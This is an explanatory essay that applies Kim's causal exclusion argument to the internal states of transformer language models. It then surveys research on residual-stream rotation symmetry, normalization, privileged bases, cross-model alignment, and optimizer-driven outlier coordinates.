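# What realizes a neural network's high-level states when neurons are not a privileged basis

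## The exclusion argument and the parts of a language model

The exclusion argument in the philosophy of mind concerns whether thoughts, feelings and other mental states can cause anything. The best-known version comes from Jaegwon Kim. Its conclusion is that a high-level property distinct from the physical state underneath it makes no causal contribution of its own. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, for example, a pattern of activity in the brain is already enough to set the arm moving, so it is hard to see what the thirst contributes. Kim aimed the argument at philosophers who hold that the mind depends wholly on the body but is distinct from it, a popular position since the 1970s.

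A similar worry arises for artificial neural networks. Researchers who study the insides of language models often explain an answer by citing a high-level state. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin", the explanation is that it first reached an internal state that represents Texas. This sounds like a causal explanation, but the Texas state is realized by numbers, and the numbers by electrical switching in a chip. If these lower-level events are enough to produce the answer, the Texas state seems to play no causal role, just like the thirst.

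In the exclusion argument, a network's "lower level" could be the chip, the arithmetic, or one of two sets of numbers inside the model. Some of those numbers are coordinates that depend on a choice of axes, and a different choice would not change what the model does. To tell whether the argument has the same form for each of these lower levels, we need to look at both the argument and the network in some detail.

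### Kim's argument

Kim starts from supervenience. High-level facts supervene on low-level facts when the high-level facts cannot differ unless the low-level facts do. For example, the beauty of a painting supervenes on its physical makeup, since two canvases with the same paint in the same places cannot differ in beauty. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri's *The “Supervenience Argument”* gives a stricter version, in which anything with a high-level property also has some physical property such that anything with that physical property must have the high-level one.

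A realizer is the lower-level state that, on a given occasion, makes it the case that a higher-level state is present. The term comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, pain is the state that tissue damage causes and that leads to groans and efforts to protect the injury. Some neural state plays that role in humans, and probably a quite different one does in octopuses. Philosophers call this multiple realization, meaning that different low-level states can realize the same high-level state. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, gives a simpler example. A drug is sleep-inducing because it has some property that causes sleep, and that property is the realizer. Block states the exclusion argument in terms of supervenience rather than realization, because the supervenience of the mental on the physical is a basic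 tenet of materialism, whereas functionalism is not. In either version, the argument needs only the premise that the presence of the low-level state guarantees the presence of the high-level state.

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, states the premises for the mental and the physical. In a wording that covers high-level states in general, they are:

1. Supervenience. Every high-level state has a low-level realizer, and nothing can differ at the high level without differing at the low level.
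2. Distinctness. A high-level state is not identical with its low-level realizer.
3. Causal closure. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. No overdetermination. An effect with one sufficient cause at a given time has no other, distinct cause at that time, apart from rare cases in which independent causes happen to converge.

An event is overdetermined when it has two causes that would each have been enough, as when two members of a firing squad hit the prisoner together and either bullet would have killed him. Causal closure guarantees a physical cause but allows a second cause alongside it, which the fourth premise rules out. *Mental Causation* (2003, revised 2023), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, collects the usual grounds for both premises. The main ground for closure is that physics has explained one physical event after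 another without ever needing a specifically mental cause. The ground for the fourth premise is that overdetermination would be odd, because two separate causal processes would have to produce the same bodily movement every time anybody did anything.

Suppose that a high-level state M causes another high-level state M*, as thirst might cause an intention to drink. By supervenience, M* has a realizer, P*. Once P* is present, M* has to be present too, whatever happened beforehand. M* therefore seems to have two rival explanations, that M caused it and that P* realizes it. Kim reconciles them by holding that M causes M* by causing P*. The general principle is that the only way to bring about a supervening property is to bring about something it supervenes on. For example, a painter can make a picture more beautiful only by changing the paint.

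M has a realizer P, present at the same moment. P is enough for M, and M is by hypothesis enough for P*, so P is enough for P*. Kim also argues counterfactually that without P there would have been no M, and without M no P*. Either way, P* has two causes at the same time, M and P. By distinctness they are separate causes, and the fourth premise requires us to reject one. If we rejected P, P* would still be a physical event with a cause, so closure would require a physical cause at that same time, and we would again have to choose between M and a physical cause. We must therefore reject M as a cause of P*.

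```
M  - - ->  M*      (apparent causation)
|          |
P  ----->  P*      (actual causation)
```

The vertical lines stand for realization. The only causal process in this picture runs from P to P*, and M and M* accompany it. Kim compares M and M* to two successive shadows of a moving car. The second shadow always follows the first, but the first does not produce it.

Someone who accepts supervenience, closure and the ban on overdetermination must therefore conclude either that M is identical with P and causes whatever P causes, or that M is distinct from P and causes nothing. Kim preferred identity wherever it was available. If a high-level state can be defined by its causal role, then being in that state on a given occasion is just being in its realizer, and that particular occurrence has all the realizer's causal powers. He thought there was reason to believe that this works for cognitive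 states such as beliefs, and that it fails for the felt quality of experience. Even where it works, a kind such as pain loses its unity, because pains with different realizers have different causal powers.

### Where the argument is open to dispute

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri found a gap in the reasoning, hidden by the ambiguous use of "M" and "P". The letters sometimes stand for properties, such as being in pain, and sometimes for particular occurrences of those properties, such as this pain now. The distinctness premise is about properties, while the ban on two causes is about occurrences. If m and p are the occurrences, the premises show only that m *is* p, not that m has no effects. To get the stronger conclusion, Kim must also assume that occurrences of different properties are always different occurrences, which he had defended in earlier work on events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that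 this begs the question against anyone who thinks that each mental event is a physical event although mental and physical properties differ.

Their point also applies to networks. On one run of a model, the Texas state could be the same event as a certain pattern of numbers, even if standing for Texas and having that pattern are different properties, because other patterns stand for Texas on other runs. This is a reasonable way to let the Texas state be a cause, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. In an example that Block takes from Fred Dretske, a singer shatters a glass by shrieking some words. The event has a pitch, a loudness and a meaning, and the meaning has nothing to do with the breaking. Similarly, even if a single event is both a pattern of numbers and a Texas state, one can still ask whether it leads to "Austin" because it is a Texas state. Kim hinted that the exclusion argument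 could take this form but never wrote it out, and Marras and Yli-Vakkuri doubt that a convincing version exists.

The fourth premise is the other main point of dispute. In the firing squad, either shot could have happened without the other. M and P are not independent in this way, because P guarantees M. Kim agrees, and infers that a high-level state and its realizer are not a genuine case of overdetermination, so the exception in the premise does not help M. Many critics draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that overdetermination was objectionable because it involved a coincidence, and that there is no coincidence when one cause guarantees the other. In the Stanford entry's example, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. His foot causes her discomfort and so does Gus, and nobody thinks that one of them must be redundant. Block rejects the picture of causal work as a fixed quantity that P uses up.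 He argues that if there are causal laws at several levels, the work that sufficient causes do at different levels cannot be added together. Other critics would decide whether M or P is the cause by asking which one makes the difference to the effect.

In Marras and Yli-Vakkuri's reconstruction, the exclusion argument does not need closure. Supervenience already implies that P is a cause of P*, and this, together with distinctness and the ban on overdetermination, contradicts the claim that M is a cause. Kim also has a shorter version of the argument, which does need closure because it uses that premise to establish the physical cause directly.

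### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. All later processing is arithmetic on these vectors.

The arithmetic involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whether the question is about Dallas or Oslo. The network computes activations anew for each input, and an activation vector is a list of them. The Texas state comes and goes with the input, so its realizer has to include activations. The weights matter too, because they determine what the rest of the network does with a given activation vector. Two networks with different weights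 could treat the same vector differently.

Each layer of a transformer has two components. Attention moves information between token positions: its output at one position is built from weighted sums of vectors computed at the positions it draws on. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Both components write their results into the residual stream, the running sum of vectors, one per token position, that every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it by a simple recurrence. If r₀ is the vector for the token at the start, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of attention and of the MLP in layer i, then

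rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ.

So information passes from one layer to the next at a given position only through this sum. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

Neurons sit inside the MLP. In a simple design, and leaving aside a rescaling step, the MLP takes the residual-stream vector r at one position and computes for each hidden unit k a value

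hₖ = σ(wₖ · r + bₖ),

where wₖ and bₖ are weights, the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and σ is a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The unit then adds hₖ times a fixed vector of its own to the MLP's output. A neuron is one such hidden unit, and what matters for later is that σ applies to each unit separately. Usage varies on this point. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of methods for finding the causes of network behaviour, use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a layer's output vector. The narrower sense, which keeps neurons and residual-stream coordinates apart, is the one in use from here on.

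Researchers who look for something like Texas inside a network usually look for a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. A feature is commonly assumed to correspond to a direction in the space of activation vectors. Its value in a given state, called its reading, is the projection of the activation vector on that direction. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 1) and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the direction were (1, 0), the reading would be the first coordinate. In general, a feature's direction is a weighted mixture of many coordinates, so nobody can find it by inspecting coordinates one at a time. Mueller and colleagues note that finding such directions takes extra tools, such as a classifier or a second network trained on the first one's activations.

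An intervention sets an internal value of the network from outside and leaves the rest of the computation to run, so that one can observe what changes in the output. Let z be the internal value, z₁ what it would naturally be on input x, z₂ the replacement, and m some measure of the output, for instance the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". The effect of the intervention is then

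m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where "do" marks that the experimenter imposed the value. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value that z takes on a different prompt. Interventions support causal claims that correlations cannot, since a reading that merely accompanies an answer may contribute nothing to it.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The running example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned from its training text to associate Dallas directly with Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it did both in parallel. When they replaced the features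 for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later obtained comparable results using the neurons of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

In Kim's notation, M is the high-level state "the state is Texas", present partway through the model's layers, and M* is "the answer is Austin". P is whatever low-level state realizes M, and P* is the low-level state that realizes M*, such as a set of output scores with "Austin" at the top. M can bring about the answer only by bringing about P*, because the model can answer "Austin" only through the low-level state that constitutes giving that answer. Likewise, an intervention can put the model into a California state only by changing some numbers. But P, given the rest of the network, already suffices for P*, so if M is distinct from P, it makes no further causal contribution.

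The qualification "given the rest of the network" is needed because the Texas state alone does not suffice for "Austin". If the question had been about the largest city, the Texas state would have led to "Houston". Likewise, P yields P* only together with the weights and the activations that carry the request for a capital. Kim's reasoning still holds as long as the background is the same for M and P.

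To the extent that the shortcut from Dallas to Austin and the other route would each be enough to produce the answer, the answer is overdetermined in the same way as a death by firing squad, by two processes that could each occur without the other. M and P are not related in this way, because P cannot occur without M.

Kim wrote the argument for minds and brains, but it applies equally to any high-level state of a network, because its premises require only a state that depends on a lower-level state and is distinct from it. Kim describes the exclusion principle as neutral between mental and physical causes, and Marras and Yli-Vakkuri observe that the same reasoning applies to biological, chemical or aesthetic properties. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) gives the example of a computer playing a video, where the question is whether the chip's activity or the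 video-player program causes the picture on the screen. An argument that works at every level threatens to imply that only the lowest level of physics causes anything, an objection called causal drainage.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) applies Kim's premises to machine consciousness, which involves the felt quality of experience. Kim thought felt quality could not be defined by its causal role. That problem doesn't arise for the Texas state, which we can describe by its causes, such as a mention of Dallas, and its effects, such as "Austin" when the question is about a capital. On Kim's view, the natural conclusion is therefore that each occurrence of the Texas state is identical with its realizer and does everything the realizer does.

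### Four candidates for P

That verdict needs a definite P. In the case of the brain Kim could write the letter and leave neuroscience to fill it in. In a network every number is open to inspection, and the trouble is that several low-level descriptions fit the same run:

- Transistors: the electrical states of the switches in the chip while the model runs.
- Floating-point operations: the individual additions and multiplications of rounded numbers that the chip carries out.
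- Neuron activations: the values of the hidden units in the MLP layers.
- Residual-stream vectors: the running sum at a token position between one layer and the next.

If the Texas state is identical with its realizer, it cannot be identical with two different things. The candidates for the realizer also differ in how they meet the premises. Kim states causal closure as a claim about physical events. Transistor states are physical events, but a vector of activations is primarily a mathematical description of what the chip computes. For activations, the premise would have to be that every activation with a cause in the run has a sufficient cause among the weights and earlier activations.

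## Rotating the residual stream without changing what the model does

The numbers that describe a residual-stream vector depend on the basis, the set of axes along which the vector is measured. In the same way, a town's coordinates depend on which way the map's grid points. If we rotate the axes of a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the model still gives the same answer to every prompt.

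Researchers call a basis privileged when something about the network (its architecture, its training or its use) sets it apart from a random rotation of it. A rotation is a change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles. In matrix form it is a square matrix R with RᵀR = I. Here Rᵀ, the transpose, is R with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Multiplying by Rᵀ therefore undoes multiplying by R. (Mirror reflections satisfy the same equation, and "rotation" covers them too in what follows.)

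### Why the rotation cancels

Every component of a transformer accesses the residual stream only through weight matrices. The embedding matrix, which supplies the first vector for each token, and the output matrices of attention and the MLP write to the stream. Other matrices read from it. Attention has three of these, which compute the queries, keys and values that determine how much each position takes from the others and what it receives. The MLP has one, whose rows are the neurons' weights wₖ. The last reading matrix produces the output scores.

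Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, a paper on training methods, set out the recipe for changing axes. Multiply every writing matrix on the left by R, and every reading matrix on the right by Rᵀ. Everything that enters the stream now arrives rotated, so the vector r becomes Rr. When a reading matrix W acts on it, the result is

(W Rᵀ)(R r) = W (RᵀR) r = W r.

The two changes cancel, so every neuron, attention weight and output score has the same value as before, and only the stream's coordinates change.

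All the layers have to use the same rotation R because each layer adds its output to the stream. If the vector so far is Rr and the MLP adds Rm, the total is R(r + m), which is the old total in the new coordinates. If the MLP used some other rotation S, the total would be Rr + Sm, which is not a rotation of r + m, and later layers could not separate the two parts. Gong and colleagues tested this on a small, randomly initialized transformer with about a million weights. One shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, while a separate random rotation for each matrix changed them considerably.

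In a two-dimensional example, the state is (3, 4) and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature's reading is their dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The rotation R with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns the state into (5, 0), since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. It also turns the feature's direction into (1, 0), so the reading is still 5. The last two rows of the table show what happens if a later layer then adds the vector (1, 2), which R turns into (2.2, 0.4).

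| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| State | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Feature direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Reading | 5 | 5 |
| State after the later layer | (4, 6) | (7.2, 0.4) |
| New reading | 7.2 | 7.2 |

If the feature represented Texas, both models would represent Texas equally strongly and predict "Austin" with equal confidence. But the second coordinate is 4 in the first model and 0 in its rotated copy, so someone labelling coordinates one at a time would find it active in the first model and inactive in the copy.

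### What normalization allows

The cancellation so far works for any invertible matrix, if one uses its inverse in place of the transpose. What narrows the choice to rotations is normalization, the rescaling step that sits between the stream and the matrices that read it. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMSNorm(x) = α · x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d).

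Here d is the number of coordinates and α is a learned scale. The sum of squares is the squared length of the vector, which a rotation preserves. For example, rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) leaves its RMS at about 3.54. Rotating and then normalizing therefore gives the same result as normalizing and then rotating, so the cancellation still holds. A matrix that stretched the space would change the divisor, and the cancellation would fail.

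LayerNorm, the older design, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which depends on the axes. The state (3, 4) has mean 3.5 and becomes (−0.5, 0.5), which the rotation then turns into (0.1, 0.7). Rotating the state first gives (5, 0), which has mean 2.5 and becomes (2.5, −2.5). The discrepancy is large here because subtracting the mean removes the component along the vector (1, 1), which is one of only two dimensions. In a model with 768 coordinates, it removes one of 768. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, worked out that with the mean subtracted, the exact symmetry consists of the rotations that leave the vector of all ones unchanged. When Gong and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm in their small test model, a shared rotation changed its predictions only very slightly.

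Even that small loss is avoidable. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) rewrote LayerNorm as a matrix that subtracts the mean, followed by RMSNorm. Merging that matrix into the adjacent weights gives a model that allows every rotation.

In practice, models of both designs usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain after normalizing. With gains of 2 and 1, (3, 4) becomes (6, 4). After a rotation, the same stretch generally can't be written as one gain per coordinate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if each gain must still act on a single coordinate, an RMSNorm model allows only reordering the coordinates and changing their signs. A LayerNorm model allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping all the signs together. The proof assumes that no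 two coordinates have identical gains at every normalization step, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

The residual stream can again be rotated in any way once the normalization gains are multiplied into the weights that read from it. For example, gains of 2 and 1 turn (3, 4) into (6, 4), and reading that along (0.6, 0.8) gives 6.8. Reading (3, 4) directly along (1.2, 0.8) gives the same result. The model can therefore compute the same function after any rotation, although the usual weight format, which stores the gains separately, doesn't allow every rotation.

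Engineers already use this freedom to compress models. Storing activations with fewer bits works badly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and a rotation spreads the large values out. The choice of rotation does not affect the full-precision model's accuracy, but it does affect the compressed model's, because rounding acts on one coordinate at a time. *SpinQuant* (2024) describes a method that searches for a good rotation of the stream. *ConQuR* (2026) merges its rotation into the weights, so the finished model needs no extra arithmetic.

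### Where the symmetry stops

Rounding treats each coordinate separately, and so does the MLP's nonlinear function, which is part of every transformer. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the hidden values (3, −4) into (3, 0). The rotation R from the example then turns (3, 0) into (1.8, −2.4). Rotating first turns (3, −4) into (−1.4, −4.8), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The order matters, so no adjustment of the weights on either side can compensate for the rotation.

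Some changes to a layer's neurons do preserve what the model computes. Swapping the two neurons gives (−4, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3), the old output in swapped order. A layer's neurons can therefore be renumbered as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. ReLU neurons can also be rescaled, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights doubles its output whenever it is active, and halving its outgoing weights restores the original effect. Theus and colleagues note that a ReLU neuron can even be split into two partial copies whose outputs add up to the original. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, permits only renumbering.

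So the MLP's neurons form a privileged basis because of the architecture alone. Models that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream have the same hidden values, and the computation picks out neuron 512 of a layer in a way that it does not pick out coordinate 512 of the stream. However, a privileged neuron need not represent anything recognizable, and it may respond to several unrelated things.

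### Rotating a trained model

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, tested this algebra on a working language model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). If the basis is arbitrary, a feature should point in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to any one coordinate, which is under 3 percent in their model of 1,280 coordinates. Real models nevertheless had a few coordinates with extreme values. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed these to the Adam optimizer, but another possible explanation was that rounding in the computation made some axes better than others.

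They trained a 200-million-parameter model with an RMSNorm that had a single scale instead of one gain per coordinate. This model performed as well as the LayerNorm version. Then they drew a random rotation and multiplied it into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, as described above. The unrotated model's test loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, was about 3.02 nats. Rotations raised the loss slightly on average, by much less than the difference between two models trained from different random starting points.

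Rotating a trained model tests only how it runs. Training could still depend on the axes, so Elhage and colleagues also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, all layers read from and wrote to the stream through the same rotation, so they computed in one basis and communicated in another. In the second, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both learned about as well as the ordinary model, and within roughly a billion tokens of training the loss curves were the same up to noise. The second model could use different rotations because each weight matrix could adapt to its rotation during training. The rule that all layers must share one R applies to rotating a model whose weights are already trained.

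These experiments used one size of model and a normalization chosen to make the symmetry exact. Later work has examined when the symmetry holds in models as people actually build them. Sweeney applied the permitted reorderings and sign changes to seven networks, including Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters, and no output score moved by more than about 0.0001. In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, flipping signs independently is not permitted, and doing so moved the scores by as much as 106. Other researchers have asked whether independently trained models end up in different bases.

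### Models trained separately

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and 512 stream coordinates, each trained independently from a different random seed. McCann ran the same text through all nine and recorded the stream at seven points. At each point, McCann computed the rotation that brought each of the other eight models' activations as close as possible to the first model's, for a total of 56 rotations. This is an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which has an exact solution.

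The 56 fitted rotations resembled random ones on two measures. The first is the distance between a fitted matrix R and the identity matrix, which is the square root of the summed squares of the entries of R − I. That sum equals 2d − 2 tr(R), where d = 512 is the dimension of the space and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation in many dimensions, tr(R) is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The average over the fits was 31.99. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices, which record the angles of rotation, with those of matrices drawn at random, and found no detectable difference.

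A reshuffling of the coordinates could pass both checks, because it also moves nearly everything off the diagonal and has angles spread around the circle. McCann therefore looked for the reshuffling nearest to each R. The nearest was about 29.6 away, only 7 percent closer than the identity, and searching over all reshufflings gives about the same improvement for a purely random matrix. To a first approximation, then, each coordinate in one model corresponds to a mixture of all the coordinates in another.

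A Procrustes fit returns a rotation for any two sets of activations, related or not, so better evidence is whether a tool trained on one model works on another after the rotation. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of features, on the first model. Applied unchanged to the other models, it did worse than guessing the average activation at every point from the third layer on. After the rotation, it recovered between 85 and 99 percent of the variation in their activations.

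The readings of single features recovered less well. The correlation between a feature's activity in two models rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the point in the stream. This is a large improvement, but a rotation still leaves much of the difference unexplained.

Caution is also warranted because the paper has a single author, its largest model is tiny by current standards, and one of its results fits the rotation account poorly. The directions that the autoencoders assign to features matched closely from model to model in the unrotated coordinates, but a rotation of the activations should have rotated these directions too. McCann's explanation, that only the half of the autoencoder that computes the readings is misaligned, does not make clear why the directions did not rotate.

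McCann also trained several copies of a two-layer transformer, with about 104,000 weights, to check sequences of brackets. Even after a search over rotations, renumberings and rescalings, the worst mismatch between the weights of two copies was about 280 times the limit McCann had set in advance. The importance of each part in one copy predicted its importance in another only moderately well, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. So two independently trained models are not rotated copies of each other in the exact sense of the derivation, although their activations are similar up to a change of axes.

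The models may be close in a practical sense even if their weights are not similar. Theus and colleagues took pairs of independently trained GPT-2 models, rotated one model's residual stream to match the other's, and matched up their neurons and attention heads. When they then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions, the loss stayed low or hardly rose. Reordering neurons alone had often failed to achieve this for transformers.

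Comparing activations cannot show whether one model could use another's states. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with an intervention on a task very like the Dallas question. They took small models, each trained on text in only one language, and used pairs of translated sentences to fit a rotation from the English model to the German one. They then prompted the English model about the capital of one country and the German model about the capital of another. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the German model's stream vectors at the position of the country's name with the rotated English ones.

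This raised the probability of the English prompt's capital in 85 percent of cases. Vectors from the German model did so in 98 percent, and random vectors in about half. English vectors without the rotation did worse than random ones, presumably because they had a different meaning under the German model's weights. Across five target languages, the rotated vectors succeeded in 66 to 85 percent of cases. The measure is lenient because it counts any increase in the right capital's probability, even if that capital doesn't become the model's answer, and Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer that worked best for each language. But they fitted the rotation on ordinary sentences, not questions about capitals, so it must have carried over something the German model could use.

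*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) went further and chose the basis in advance. Oskin first found that two 125-million-parameter models trained from different seeds represented their intermediate concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, as expected by chance, although the directions they used to produce their final scores agreed well. Oskin then drew a random basis and added a term to the training objective that rewarded the first half of the network for organizing its activations along that basis. Seven of eight such models trained successfully, adopted the prescribed basis, and performed within the ordinary range on language benchmarks.

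Single coordinates in different models agree slightly better than randomly rotated ones, though, which suggests that the choice of axes isn't left entirely to chance. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran 627 sentences through 12 language models and matched each coordinate of one model with its most similar coordinate in another. The average correlation on new sentences was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes did better in all twelve comparisons. McCann's checks describe each rotation as a whole, so they could easily miss a preference this slight.

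### The comparison with gauge symmetry

Physicists call this kind of freedom a gauge symmetry, meaning that several sets of numbers describe the same situation and one has to pick a set to do any calculation. For example, adding ten volts to every point of a circuit changes no current, because only differences in voltage have effects. Van Nierop argued that transformers have the same kind of redundancy and counted it. A LayerNorm model with d coordinates has (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 independent ways to rotate its stream, which comes to 293,761 for the smallest GPT-2. Including the freedom inside the attention heads, about 1.5 million of that model's 117 million parameters, or 1.3 percent, are redundant.

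The comparison is less exact in one respect. Gauge theories in physics allow a different choice at every point in space and time, whereas a transformer allows one choice of axes for the whole stream, because each layer adds to what earlier layers wrote. Van Nierop showed that one could give each layer its own rotation by inserting an extra matrix into every skip connection, which carries the stream past a layer. The ordinary transformer is the special case in which all these matrices are the identity.

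Physicists often handle a redundancy by working only with quantities that stay the same whichever description is chosen. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes treating transformers this way. In the example with (3, 4), this approach would drop the coordinates but keep the reading of 5, the vector's length, and its angle to the feature's direction. For a physicist, two descriptions that differ only by a gauge choice describe the same situation. But a model and its rotated copy store different numbers in memory even though they compute the same function, and the chips running them are in different electrical states.

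## Why trained models still favour some coordinates

Trained transformers treat some axes of their residual stream differently from others, even though a rotation changes nothing that a transformer computes. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other, and Elhage and colleagues set out to explain why. They defined an outlier as any value in the stream with an absolute value above 6. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced at least one outlier over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the number grew from layer to layer.

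Which coordinates a trained model favours depends little on the text it is reading. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that in GPT-2 and Llama models the same coordinates take extreme values whatever the input, and that the most extreme values occur at the first token.

### The kurtosis test

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme numbers dominate a list. If the coordinates of an activation vector are x₁ to x_d and their mean is μ, then

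kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − μ)²)².

The fourth power weights extreme values heavily. For example, a list of 100 numbers that are all zero except for a 10 and a −10 has a kurtosis of 200 / 2² = 50. A bell curve (Gaussian distribution) has a kurtosis of 3.

A vector whose features point in random directions should also have a kurtosis of 3. The standard way to pick a random direction is to draw each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescale the vector to length one. This works because a cloud of such points looks the same from every angle. The coordinates of a randomly oriented feature therefore look like Gaussian draws. An activation vector is a sum of such features, each multiplied by its reading, and a sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian.

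Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the result was almost exactly 3. A kurtosis above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features lying exactly on the axes would also give 3 if their values followed a bell curve.

### LayerNorm and rounding

Because LayerNorm's output depends on the axes, Elhage and colleagues tested whether it causes the outliers. When they replaced it with the single-scale RMSNorm, the outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.

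Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had instead suggested rounding as the cause. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses the small one's last digits. A model might therefore perform better by keeping its largest features in coordinates of their own. The rotation experiments count against this explanation, since the rotated models worked as well as the ordinary one.

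In both models with built-in rotations, the stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared at full strength in the axes in which the layers compute, but when every read and write had its own rotation, those axes showed only slight signs of outliers. So the outliers follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and they are strong only if many layers share those axes.

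### The Adam optimizer

An optimizer adjusts the weights during training using the gradient, a list of how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size.

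Adam scales each gradient entry separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights write to the two coordinates of a small stream and have the gradient (3, 4). In a copy of the model rotated by the matrix R from the earlier example, the gradient is (5, 0). Gradient descent moves the original along (3, 4) and the copy along (5, 0). These are the same step in rotated coordinates, so the two models still compute the same function. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, which gives (1, 1) for the original and (1, 0) for the copy. Rotating (1, 1) by R gives (1.4, −0.2), not (1, 0), so after one step the two models no longer compute the same function.

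Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation left. Later work suggests how Adam could keep a coordinate large. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a coordinate stays large only if the gradient pushes its weights up faster than decay shrinks them. Adam divides the gradient by the root of its average square, which greatly enlarges a small but steady gradient. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured the gradient's push in Pythia, a family of open language models. Relative to the size of the weights, the raw push on the large coordinates was about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01. After Adam's division it was above the decay rate, while the push on randomly chosen coordinates stayed near zero.

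### Training without Adam's axes

The direct test is to change the optimizer. Kaul and colleagues trained the same 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model in five ways. RMSProp is similar to Adam but keeps only the average of the squared gradient. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
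| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two gradient-descent models were trained for eight times as long as the others. OrthoAdam, Kaul and colleagues' own method, draws a random rotation for each set of weights, rotates the gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Adam still favours some axes, but they differ for each set of weights and are unrelated to the residual stream's coordinates. With OrthoAdam, the model learned about as well as with ordinary Adam, and the outliers disappeared.

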